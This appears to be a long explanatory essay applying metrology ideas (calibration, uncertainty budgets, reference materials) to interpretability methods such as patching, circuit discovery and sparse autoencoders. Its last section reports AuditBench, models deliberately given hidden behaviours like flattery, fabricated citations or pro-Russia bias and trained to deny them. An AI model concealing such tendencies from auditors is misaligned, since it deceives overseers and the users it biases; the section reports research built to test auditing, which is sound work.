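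Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. It suggests that interpretability researchers can start calibrating before they have a perfect standard, but it gives less reason to expect one soon. In thermometry, people already agreed fairly well about which of two things was hotter, and most early instruments put things in the same order. With circuits, changes in the analysis can lead to quite different answers, and researchers have no shared sense like that of hot and cold to judge them by.

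### Checking a fast method against an exact one

Interpretability already has something close to a calibration in one place. Activation patching is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every activation a researcher wants to replace. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons outside its attention heads, so patching each one at each of the 14 tokens in the sentence about Mary, John and the apple would take about half a million runs.

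*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients during training. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in an activation. If f(a) is the margin between "Mary" and "John" when some activation has the value a, and a′ is its value in the other sentence, then

exact effect = f(a′) − f(a)

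estimated effect = (a′ − a) × f′(a),

where f′(a) is the gradient at the original value. The estimate treats the curve as a straight line.

If f(a) = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9, so the exact effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an estimate of 4. But the gradient rises steadily from 2 to 6 along the way, and multiplying its average of 4 by the distance gives the exact effect of 8. *Integrated gradients* use this idea by averaging the gradient along the path from one value to the other. In practice, researchers average it over a limited number of points. Using five points, at 1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, gives an estimate of 7.2.

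Exact patching can therefore serve as a reference for the estimate. The JCGM defines a *reference measurement procedure* as one accepted as good enough to assess other procedures for the same kind of quantity, in particular for systematic error. No official body has accepted activation patching for this role, but researchers treat it as a reference when they compare the two methods.

The published comparisons show where the shortcut is reliable. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching in a 2023 blog post of that name, found that it worked well for small parts of GPT-2 small, such as the output of a single attention head. It did badly when he replaced the whole list of activations after a layer, because a straight line approximates such a large change less accurately.

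János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more systematic comparison in 2024. Attribution patching did better than the other fast methods they tried, but it missed some components with large effects, mainly because of saturation and cancellation. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, and when it is saturated near 1, it hardly responds to a small change in its input. On the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)), for example, the slope at z = 6 is about 0.0025. The gradient estimate for moving z to −6 is therefore a drop of 0.03, but the weight actually falls from 0.998 to 0.002. Cancellation causes errors when a component raises the output by, say, 5 along one route and lowers it by 4 along another. An error of 1 in the second estimate can then make the total effect look like zero.

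Kramár and colleagues changed the method to address both problems and added a procedure for bounding the probability that large effects remain undetected. This is much closer to a calibration with a stated uncertainty than most work in the field.

It still differs from calibrating a thermometer, because the error depends on the component and the pair of sentences, so there is no single correction to add. Unlike the fixed error of the balance, this error also doesn't cancel in comparisons. Suppose a second component is linear and has an exact effect of 5, so its estimate is also 5. Attribution patching would rank it above the component in the a² example, which has an estimate of 4 but an exact effect of 8.

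A researcher can instead patch a random sample of components exactly and see how often the estimate is badly wrong, but this check can miss rare failures. If a sample of 200 neurons contains no bad estimates, up to about 1.5% of all neurons could still have them, at 95% confidence. In GPT-2 small, that is about 550 neurons, which may include the ones that matter most.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives another reason to be careful about what counts as agreement. The circuits found with plain gradients and with a version of integrated gradients both overlapped heavily with circuits from exact interventions, but the plain-gradient circuits were less faithful. Leaving out a few components can make a circuit much less faithful, and a count of shared components doesn't show this.

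In some ways this chain is better than the dairy's. Anyone with a copy of the model can run the reference procedure, no ampoule runs out, and for a given pair of sentences the exact result has only a tiny rounding error. With a closed model, however, only the company that owns it can do the calibration.

### What an exact intervention leaves open

The exact effect depends on the replacement, so there can be more than one correct answer. In the a² example, replacing 1 with 3 changes the output by 8, replacing it with 0 changes it by −1, and replacing it with −1 changes nothing. Researchers working on language models similarly choose between a value from another sentence, an average over many sentences, and zero.

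The direction of patching also affects the result. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe patching in the opposite direction from the earlier IOI example, copying an activation from the original run into a run on an altered sentence and measuring how much of the behaviour returns. Suppose two heads each supply the right name and either is enough. Replacing one head's activation in the original run has no effect, because the other head still supplies the name. Restoring one head's activation in the altered run brings the behaviour back completely. A researcher could therefore conclude that the same head contributes nothing or that it produces the whole behaviour, depending on the direction of patching.

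Lan and colleagues also warn that an altered sentence can push activations into a range the model never normally produces, and that measuring the output in probabilities instead of raw scores can reverse the ranking of components. For example, a head that lowers the raw-score margin of "Mary" over "John" from 6 to 4 has twice the effect, in raw scores, of one that lowers it from 1 to 0 on a harder sentence. But if the margin is converted into the probability of "Mary" as against "John", the first drop is under 2 percentage points and the second is 23.

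Laboratories could settle this by fixing the procedure, as they do for hardness. The measurand would then be the effect of a stated replacement. Results from faster methods could be traceable to the fixed procedure, which would be the top of the chain.

Most papers go further and say what the component does or which components make up the mechanism. No calibration connects the effect of a head to the statement that it "copies the name". Two different algorithms for the small XOR network passed every exact intervention, so a perfect reference procedure would not have chosen between them. The draft VIM from ISO/IEC provides for a *reference examination procedure* and an *examination standard*, which would be the counterparts for nominal claims like these. To apply them to feature labels or circuit membership, researchers would first have to agree on cases where they know the right answer.

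### Tracing a claim back to its assumptions

Lan and colleagues propose another kind of chain, which they call *source-based auditing*. A reader could open a claim in an interpretability paper to see the evidence, experiments and other claims it depends on, then open each of those in turn. The links would point to particular items, such as a plot, whereas a citation normally points to a whole paper. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claims that depended on it as doubtful and alert the people following them.

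One of their examples is the IOI circuit. A researcher retested it with *causal scrubbing*, a stricter method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference, and reported in an online comment that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original margin between the names. Readers of the IOI paper could easily miss that comment, so it would help to link the claim to it.

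The proposed graph would be a real improvement, especially because papers often leave their assumptions unstated. Metrologists use their records in a similar way when they discover a faulty standard and look up every instrument calibrated with it. But the links in the graph are arguments, and its chains end at assumptions that are "subjectively satisfactory for the current debate", whereas a calibration chain ends at a reference that everyone in the field uses. Different researchers may draw different graphs for the same claim, and Lan and colleagues do not expect any graph to be complete.

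Lan and colleagues also suggest scoring claims for validity and passing the scores along the graph by the rules of probability. These scores would resemble measurement uncertainty. If a claim needs five independent assumptions, each scored 0.9, it gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. But the dairy's 0.01 °C came from comparing two thermometers, whereas a person or a language model would have to judge that an assumption deserves 0.9. They accept that such scores are often not objective and intend them only as suggestions. The platform is still a proposal and has no users.

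A graph of claims could still include calibrations where they exist. Suppose a paper uses attribution patching to claim that no head outside its circuit has a large effect. That claim could link to a comparison of attribution patching with exact patching, on the same model and the same kind of sentences, that reports the size of the errors. An auditor could then see how much attribution patching might have missed. The next link, from those effects to the proposed mechanism, would still be an argument rather than a calibration.

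## Stating how uncertain a result is

Each link in a calibration chain adds uncertainty, and certificates from different laboratories are comparable only if everyone calculates it the same way. For most of the history of metrology, they did not. In 1977 the committee that supervises the BIPM asked it to deal with the problem, and the BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. According to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the main document of the GUM, 21 replied. Almost all wanted a common method, but they did not agree on one. The first edition of the GUM came out in 1993. Klauenberg, Harris and colleagues (2024) report in *The three most common needs for training on measurement uncertainty* that more than 11,000 accredited calibration laboratories must now comply with it when they state an uncertainty on a certificate.

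### The GUM method

A laboratory starts by writing its result y as a function of everything that affects it:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The inputs include corrections and outside conditions as well as readings. In *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*, Bell suggests looking for them in the instrument, the item being measured, the environment and the operator.

Each input then gets a *standard uncertainty*, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. In a *type A* evaluation, the laboratory calculates it from repeated observations. If n independent readings have a standard deviation of s, the standard uncertainty of their average is s/√n. A *type B* evaluation uses other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or long experience with the instrument. Often the laboratory knows only that an error lies between −a and +a. It then usually assumes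 that every value in this range is equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3.

For independent inputs, the *law of propagation of uncertainty* combines these figures:

u²(y) = (∂f/∂x₁)² u²(x₁) + … + (∂f/∂xₙ)² u²(xₙ)

Each derivative measures how much the result changes when one input changes. For example, the electrical power in a resistor is V²/R, so a 1% error in the voltage V changes the calculated power by about 2%, while a 1% error in the resistance R changes it by about 1%. The full formula has extra terms for inputs with related errors, such as two weights calibrated on the same faulty balance.

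The square root of the total is the *combined standard uncertainty*. Most customers want a range that very probably contains the true value, so the laboratory multiplies by a *coverage factor*, k, and reports the product as the *expanded uncertainty*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k = 2 gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A standard deviation from only a few readings is unreliable, so it needs a larger factor. Taylor and Kuyatt (1994), in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, give the example of a 100 g weight with a standard uncertainty of 0.35 mg. The expanded uncertainty is 0.70 mg with k = 2, but 0.79 mg with k = 2.26, the factor for a standard deviation from ten readings.

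### A budget for the dairy

An *uncertainty budget* is the list of inputs with their standard uncertainties. Suppose the dairy takes ten readings of the milk in its pasteuriser, and they average 72.40 °C after correction. Its budget might look like this, if we treat the 0.051 °C from its calibration chain as a standard uncertainty:

| Influence | What the dairy knows | Type | Standard uncertainty (°C) |
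|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the readings | Standard deviation of 0.06 °C over ten readings | A | 0.019 |
| Calibration | Total from the chain | B | 0.051 |
| Drift since calibration | At most 0.1 °C either way | B | 0.058 |
| Uneven milk temperature | At most 0.05 °C either way | B | 0.029 |
| Combined | | | 0.084 |

With k = 2, the dairy reports 72.40 ± 0.17 °C. It would have reported about ± 0.04 °C from the scatter alone. Taking 1,000 readings instead of ten would reduce the first row to 0.002 °C, but the expanded uncertainty would fall only from 0.17 °C to 0.16 °C. More frequent calibration would help more, because the thermometer would have less time to drift.

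### What repetition can reveal

The scatter in the first row comes from *random effects*, which change from one reading to the next and partly cancel in an average. Drift is a *systematic effect* because it shifts all ten readings by the same amount. The distinction between types A and B is separate and depends only on how the laboratory obtained the figure. For instance, if the dairy recalibrated its thermometer every month for several years, it could evaluate the drift statistically.

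The same error can be random for one laboratory and systematic for the next. When the national institute calibrates a platinum thermometer, the readings scatter a little, and some of that scatter remains in the correction on the certificate. The customer then applies this slightly wrong correction to every measurement.

Repeatability therefore reflects only random effects. A reproducibility test can also reveal some systematic effects, because a second laboratory's thermometer drifts differently, so the constant error in each laboratory shows up as a difference between their results.

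Interpretability researchers often repeat an analysis with new random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as which IOI sentences it samples. Running an analysis with ten seeds is like taking ten readings from one thermometer, since the code, the way of disabling heads and the scoring method stay the same. The spread of the ten scores gives a type A evaluation of repeatability, but it would not show whether the way of disabling heads had inflated them all.

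### A budget with nothing to calibrate against

Electrical engineers who test ferrite cores, the magnetic rings and blocks inside power converters, have found that they can calculate a measurement's uncertainty without a perfect reference. Designers need to know how much energy a core wastes as heat, but no core with a known loss exists for checking the test equipment, and published measurements disagree. In *Towards Accurate MHz Core Loss Measurements*, Kirkby and Ranjram (2026) compared results from their own laboratory and two others for one material under nominally identical conditions. The results from the two outside laboratories differed enough that using one set instead of the other would lead a designer to choose a core 35% larger. They found no manufacturer's datasheet that reported the measurement error, although the relevant standard requires test reports to include it.

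An uncertainty budget for a tester that measures power loss in magnetic cores had nine inputs, including two voltages, the core's dimensions and the number of turns of wire. One voltage was 2.656 V, and the manufacturers specified errors of at most 1% for the oscilloscope and 2.2% for the probe. Dividing each limit by √3 gives standard uncertainties of 0.015 V and 0.034 V, which combine to 0.037 V. With all nine inputs included, the loss was 999 ± 44 milliwatts per cubic centimetre, where 44 is twice the combined standard uncertainty (k = 2).

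This figure was probably too optimistic, because it assumed an ideal circuit. No reference core exists, but Kirkby and Ranjram could compare their tester with a trusted instrument on two intermediate quantities, the resistance and inductance of a coil. Seven of the first eight comparisons disagreed. They explained the differences by adding stray electrical effects inside the tester to their model. The original uncertainty budget could not have included these effects, because nobody had identified them. JCGM warns more generally that an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error but not to the stated uncertainty.

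### What a circuit's budget would contain

JCGM would like laboratories to vary everything that affects a result to evaluate the uncertainty from observed data, but concedes that they rarely have the time or resources. This is much easier with a neural network, because trying another way of disabling an attention head usually means changing some code and rerunning the model rather than building a second instrument.

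Before drawing up an uncertainty budget, a researcher has to decide which choices are part of the measurand's definition. A paper might report that a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.85 when the outputs of all other heads are set to their averages. This replacement is then part of the definition, as the diamond cone is part of the definition of Rockwell hardness, and it adds no uncertainty. But if the paper concludes that the circuit "accounts for 85% of the behaviour", other researchers could fairly test that claim with a different replacement. The choice of replacement then belongs in the budget because it can affect the result.

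The difference can be large. Suppose the 0.85 is an average over 400 sentences whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The scatter between sentences contributes 0.2/√400, or 0.01, and the researcher could report 0.85 ± 0.02. Suppose also that two other common replacements give 0.75 and 0.95. Treating every value in between as equally likely adds 0.1/√3, or 0.058, which changes the result to 0.85 ± 0.12. The assumption is crude, because researchers do not draw their methods at random, but ± 0.02 would mislead anyone who took the claim literally.

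Joseph Miller and colleagues raised this concern about real circuits in 2024, after surveying how researchers disable parts of a network to measure faithfulness. They concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. In a later paper, Méloux and two colleagues treated the search for a circuit as statistical estimation. On this view, a circuit found with one sample of sentences is an estimate, like an average height from a sample of people, and researchers can study its variance.

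A full uncertainty budget for the IOI circuit would include the sample of sentences, their wording, the altered sentences that supply replacement values, the way of disabling connections, the search method, the score, and the cutoff for accepting a circuit. The propagation formula can't combine these because it applies only to numerical results, and a circuit is a set of components and connections.

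### A standard deviation for claims

The variance of a set of numbers, which is the square of their standard deviation, equals half the average squared difference between two of them. Claims such as "early layers" and "late layers" can't be subtracted, but we can score a pair as 0 if the claims match and 1 if they differ. The average of these scores is the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different claims. Ajay Pravin Mahale, the only author of the preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, calls this the *flip rate*:

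F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses, n_c is the number that led to claim c, and the sum runs over all claims. If six of ten analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, then F = 1 − (6×5 + 4×3)/(10×9), which is about 0.53.

How to interpret a flip rate depends on the number of possible claims, because with many analyses and k possible claims, the rate can't exceed about 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two claims and 89% for nine. The formula also weights every disagreement equally, so "early" versus "middle" counts as much as "early" versus "late".

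### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale used the flip rate to compare analyses of IOI in GPT-2 small. The analyses differed in seven choices, and every option came from published software. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a claim about whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was "sparse", "moderate" or "distributed". Mahale registered the program and the analysis plan before the main run.

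Only 7,561 of the combinations produced a circuit that passed the cutoff and therefore yielded a claim. Among these, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim was a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers (28.5%). In a typical pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both.

The nearest thing to a budget is the flip rate that remains when two analyses share one of the choices:

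| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Score | 59.4% |
| Way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Cutoff for accepting a circuit | 70.7% |
| Source of altered sentences | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

In the dairy's budget, the squares of the four uncertainties add up to the square of the total. Here, the seven reductions add up to only about 25 of the 73 percentage points, so the choices do not act independently, and fixing any one of them leaves most of the disagreement. The choice of score matters most, but the 59.4% mainly describes one of the four scores, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the pairs used to calculate that figure.

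Fixing the seed, which in this study determines the sample of prompts, removes less than a tenth of a percentage point of disagreement. This figure can't establish that the analyses are highly repeatable. If every analysis had returned a claim at random, two analyses with the same seed would have disagreed as often as any others, so fixing the seed would have removed nothing. A direct test would compare runs that differ only in their seed. The other choices explain about 88% of the variance in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale, which is some indirect evidence that seeds matter little. A researcher who tried only new seeds would still miss the disagreement that comes from using a different score.

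### How much of the disagreement is about size

The two most common claims, which Mahale describes as contradictory, may be partly compatible because they describe circuits of very different sizes. Most of the sparse circuits are mainly in the late layers, and most of the distributed ones are mainly in the early layers. One researcher might have found the few connections with the most direct effect on the answer, and another might have found these along with much of the earlier processing.

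When the comparison includes only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate for discovered circuits drops to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. The discovered circuits therefore carry information about the model. Without matching for size, random circuits look more stable than the discovered ones, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the network and so always leads to the same claim.

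The 27% flip rate understates the disagreement, though, because circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections all led to a single claim, as did random circuits of those sizes. Without those sizes, the flip rate rises to about 45% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 70% for random ones.

Other features of the study make the disagreement look worse than it might be among careful researchers. A third of the claims came from circuits with only ten of the network's 32,491 connections. The smallest circuits gave the right answer about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Few people would publish such a circuit as an explanation of how the model solves the task.

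The rule for accepting circuits may explain how they got in. It rejected 52.3% of the combinations overall, but 78% of those scored by *sufficiency* and only 0.3% of those scored by *comprehensiveness*. Sufficiency, which is close to faithfulness, measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed. Cutting ten connections could easily ruin a behaviour that those ten could not produce alone. Because of the uneven rejection rates, 52% of the claims rest on comprehensiveness and only 12% on sufficiency. Mahale disclosed these rates before registering the plan and reports the composition of the final set. But the study does not establish how often researchers would disagree if they all required a circuit to perform the task without the rest of the network.

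### Could different circuits be the same mechanism?

A flip rate would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that when the task stayed the same but the statistics of the input text changed, circuit searches found circuits with different components that carried out the same computation. If the same is true of IOI, two analysts who named different layers could be describing the same mechanism.

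Mahale tested this by recording which examples each circuit got right. On average, two circuits agreed, with both right or both wrong, on 60.3% of examples. Some agreement is bound to happen by chance. If two circuits are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% of examples and both wrong on 9%, and so agree on 58%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

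κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these circuits κ was 0.015, so knowing that one circuit had made a mistake on a sentence barely helped predict whether another would.

The circuits that scored no better than guessing would have lowered κ regardless of the others, but they can't fully explain the low values. κ was below 0.05 at every circuit size, even where the circuits were about 95% accurate and agreed on 92% of the examples. So these circuits are not interchangeable, and the simplest version of the objection fails.

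Comparing two circuits' right and wrong answers is only a rough test of whether they share a mechanism. When both are right 95% of the time, κ depends almost entirely on the remaining 5%, and those may be sentences where the two names have nearly equal scores. Two circuits could use the same method and still fail on different sentences of this kind, because each leaves out different minor components. Different methods can also produce the same answers, as both algorithms for the small XOR network did on every input. A better test would be to intervene on corresponding steps in both circuits and check that their outputs change in the same way.

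*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the input text, while Mahale varied both the text and the method of analysis, including how the rest of the network was disabled. Different texts might lead to equivalent circuits even if different methods of analysis do not.

All of Mahale's figures come from one small model and one task. Larger models have more layers and components, and it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the flip rate. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family that can also do IOI, but had not run it when the preprint came out in August 2026.

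### A rule for filing claims

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim based on a circuit is stable enough to include. The company lists every analysis that a competent researcher could defend, with a citation for each option, runs them all, and calculates what share led to the most common claim. It may file the claim only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance. For IOI the share was 41.1%, below the 80% required by the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. Even a simplified statement with only two possible versions reached 73%.

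Mahale's rule is something like expanded uncertainty in reverse. A metrologist fixes the coverage at about 95% and reports how wide the range must be, whereas under Mahale's rule one starts with a single claim and checks whether its coverage is high enough. A company could follow the metrologist and report the smallest set of claims that covers 95% of the analyses. For IOI, that set would contain seven of the nine claims, including early, middle and late layers. An auditor would learn almost nothing from it about where the behaviour happens, except that the evidence did not settle the question.

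A high share would not show that the claim was true, since all the analyses could have the same flaw, as repeated readings can. The share also depends on what goes into the list. Suppose 12 of 20 analyses (60%) agree. If the company ran each of those 12 with ten different seeds and counted every run, 120 of 128 (94%) would agree, and the claim would pass with a tolerance of 10%. Requiring the same number of seeds for every analysis would prevent this, but the company could still pad the list with search methods that differ only slightly. A regulator could prevent that by writing the list itself, but it would then have to judge which analyses are defensible, and Mahale designed the rule to spare regulators from deciding which analytic choice is correct.

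## Reference models for testing interpretability methods

An uncertainty budget leaves out any error that nobody has thought of. Laboratories look for such errors by measuring something whose value they already know. For example, NIST sells jars of peanut butter with a certificate that gives the amounts of various fatty acids, vitamins and minerals. If a food laboratory's result for vitamin E differs from the certificate by more than the combined uncertainties, its method is probably flawed, however repeatable its readings are.

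The peanut butter is a *certified reference material*. The institute that makes one has to show that it is homogeneous, usually by checking that jars from different parts of the batch hardly differ. The material also has to be stable until its expiry date. The institute then assigns a value with an uncertainty, often by combining results from several methods, and writes a certificate that includes the intended use. The intended use matters because peanut butter is a good check on methods for analysing fatty foods but a poor check on methods for analysing orange juice.

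A *reference model* is a neural network whose internal mechanism or hidden behaviour researchers know well enough to test interpretability methods on it. Homogeneity and stability are easy to achieve because anyone can copy the file exactly and verify the copy. Different computers may round numbers slightly differently, but this variation is much smaller than the variation between two jars of a physical reference material such as peanut butter. The difficult parts are assigning the value and making the reference model similar enough to the networks that people want to study.

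### When a reference material misleads

Suppose two hospitals measure cholesterol, one with method A and the other with method B. Both check their method on the same reference material, freeze-dried blood serum with an assigned value of 5.0 millimoles per litre.

| Sample | True value | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference material | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Patient 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
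| Patient 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Patient 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Method B reads 10% too high on fresh serum. Freeze-drying changes the serum in a way that lowers B's reading by about 9%, so the two errors cancel on the reference material. The hospital using B therefore passes its check but reports wrong results for its patients.

This material lacks *commutability*. A reference material is commutable for two methods if the relationship between their results is the same for the material as for real samples. Here B's reading divided by A's is 1.0 for the material and 1.1 for the patients. The opposite failure would occur if B were right about patients but read the freeze-dried serum as 4.5. The hospital would then multiply all its results by 1.11 to correct them, and every patient's result would be 11% too high.

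Comparing A with B on enough patients will reveal this problem, even if the patients' true values are unknown. But the result holds only for these two methods and this type of sample. A third method might be sensitive to something else that freeze-drying changes.

### Networks built from a program

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to build it in. Tracr, a tool DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models. One such program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the resulting network, one component marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages these numbers up to the current position. The assigned value is the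 list of these components and their connections.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that Tracr networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, and no two concepts share the same activations. A crude method that listed every component with non-zero weights might do well on a Tracr network but be useless on GPT-2, where nearly all weights are non-zero.

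InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that should have a known mechanism and look more natural. For 85 of them the mechanism comes from a Tracr program, and the last one has a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues first decided which components of a new network should carry out each step of the program. They then trained the network with a procedure called *Strict Interchange Intervention Training*, which repeats three steps:

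1. Replace the result of one step of the program with its value from another input, and do the same to the matching components of the network. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. Replace the activation of a component that has no assigned step, again with its value from another input. Penalise any departure from the correct output.
3. Run the network normally and penalise wrong answers.

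An older procedure used only the first and third steps, which can leave components outside the intended circuit that still affect the output. For example, a network could compute 3x + 2 by adding the outputs of three components. The first computes 3x + 2 and is the intended circuit, the second computes x, and the third computes −x. For x = 1 the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Replacing the first component's output with its value for x = 4 gives 14, as it would in the program. But replacing the second component's output with its value for x = 4 changes the total from 5 to 8, even though this component is supposed to be outside the circuit. The second training step penalises such components.

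The newer procedure seems to work. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until they passed both kinds of replacement test on all held-out inputs. They then replaced components outside the circuits one at a time. Most replacements had no effect, and the worst changed the output on 9% of inputs. In networks trained by the older procedure, replacing such components often had large effects.

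The assigned value still depends on how one replaces an activation. Replacing activations with an average over many inputs gave similar results, but setting them to zero did not. When set to zero in one network, at least half of the components outside the circuit changed the output on at least 75% of the inputs. The training procedure allows this because a component that adds the same number for every input passes the second step, where its value from another input is identical. Setting the component to zero removes that number. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true" for this reason, though they note that many researchers distrust replacement by zero. In another network, replacing one component of the assigned circuit had no measurable effect, so a search method would lose marks for leaving it out even though that would be a reasonable answer.

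InterpBench has revealed differences between methods that earlier tests could not. ACDC automatically removes a network's connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. The two had performed about equally well on circuits that people had found by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on the main InterpBench networks. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

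However, Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they made no mistakes. They suggest that the small gradients are one reason subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching did badly. If so, the training is like freeze-drying the serum, because it changes a property that affects only some methods. ACDC's advantage might then be smaller in an ordinary network.

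InterpBench tests how natural its networks are. For each of 11 tasks, it runs ACDC on a Tracr network, an InterpBench-style network and a normally trained network, then disables the components that ACDC rejects. As ACDC becomes stricter, the accuracy of the InterpBench-style networks changes much as it does in the normally trained ones, while the Tracr networks match them less closely. This is encouraging, but it involves only one search method, and commutability concerns the relation between at least two methods.

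### Activations with known features

InterpBench is of little use for testing sparse autoencoders, because each network performs a single task and has too few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a network altogether. Their program generates lists of 768 numbers that resemble a language model's activations. Each list is a sum

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N + b,

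where d₁ to d_N are fixed directions that stand for features, c₁ to c_N are their strengths on this occasion, and b is a constant. There are 16,384 features, of which about 34 are active in a typical list, so nearly all the strengths are zero. Some features belong to families, as "golden retriever" belongs to "dog" and "dog" to "animal", and a feature in a family can be active only if its parent is. In 768 dimensions, 16,384 directions can't all be perpendicular, so an active feature also shows up faintly along many other directions.

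The autoencoder receives only the sums. Researchers know the true features, so they can compare them with the items the autoencoder learned. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five types of autoencoder by treating each item as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best type reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the proportion of detections that are correct with the proportion of real occurrences that are detected, and a perfect score is 1. Probes trained on the right answers averaged 0.974.

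Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found an error that would be very hard to see in a real model. Matching pursuit autoencoders reproduced the activations more accurately than any other type but were poor at finding the features. When they made the directions overlap more, the reproductions became more accurate but the features got worse. Researchers can measure the accuracy of reproduction in any model, but this result is a good reason not to use it as a sign of quality.

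The assigned value here is about as certain as it could be, but the synthetic activations may not be enough like real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that they are, because several patterns seen in language models reappear, including the gap between autoencoders and supervised probes. But they knew about these patterns beforehand, so correctly predicting a new one would be stronger evidence. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated, and that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that the generator leaves out.

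They therefore present the benchmark as a minimum requirement. The features are simple directions by design, as sparse autoencoders assume, so an autoencoder that fails here is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real data in other respects. They estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. If such a model actually has far fewer features, the synthetic test is harder in this respect.

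Researchers can also use a reference to test the scores by which they judge a method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) does this for SAEBench, the usual set of quality scores for sparse autoencoders. One score, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as biographies in which all the doctors are men. The tester deletes the dictionary items most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. Chanin calculated this score for 35 autoencoders trained on synthetic activations and for an ideal one that he built from the true features. Eleven of the 35 scored higher than the ideal one. When the test deleted 50 or more items, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

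It is less certain that the score is equally bad for language models. When Chanin varied the settings of the synthetic data, the score's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so someone who tried only one version could have concluded that the score was excellent. But he also found that on Gemma-2-2b, with 500 items deleted, the score got worse as autoencoders trained for longer, which is the wrong direction for a measure of quality. This check needs no known features, and it makes the case against the score much stronger than the synthetic result alone does. Chanin helped to create SynthSAEBench, so an audit by someone else would still be useful.

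### Models with implanted behaviours

An auditor may care less about circuits than about whether a model has an undesirable tendency that its developer has not noticed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the 56 reference models in *AuditBench* from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to test methods for finding such tendencies. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

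Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour, by combining two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected these admissions, had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained on the rewritten versions. They used ordinary supervised training for half of the models and a method called KTO for the other half. KTO also penalises the original admissions, and it made the models reveal less.

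The assigned value is a short description of the behaviour. To confirm it, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to elicit the behaviour, and all 56 models showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. Llama may already have had other unwanted behaviours that the description leaves out, and an auditor who correctly reported one of those would get no credit.

The comparison of auditing tools used an AI agent as the auditor, so that each audit could be repeated 16 times. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that one of them was a match. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used an auxiliary model to write the beginnings of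 many different texts, which the audited model then continued without the usual chat format.

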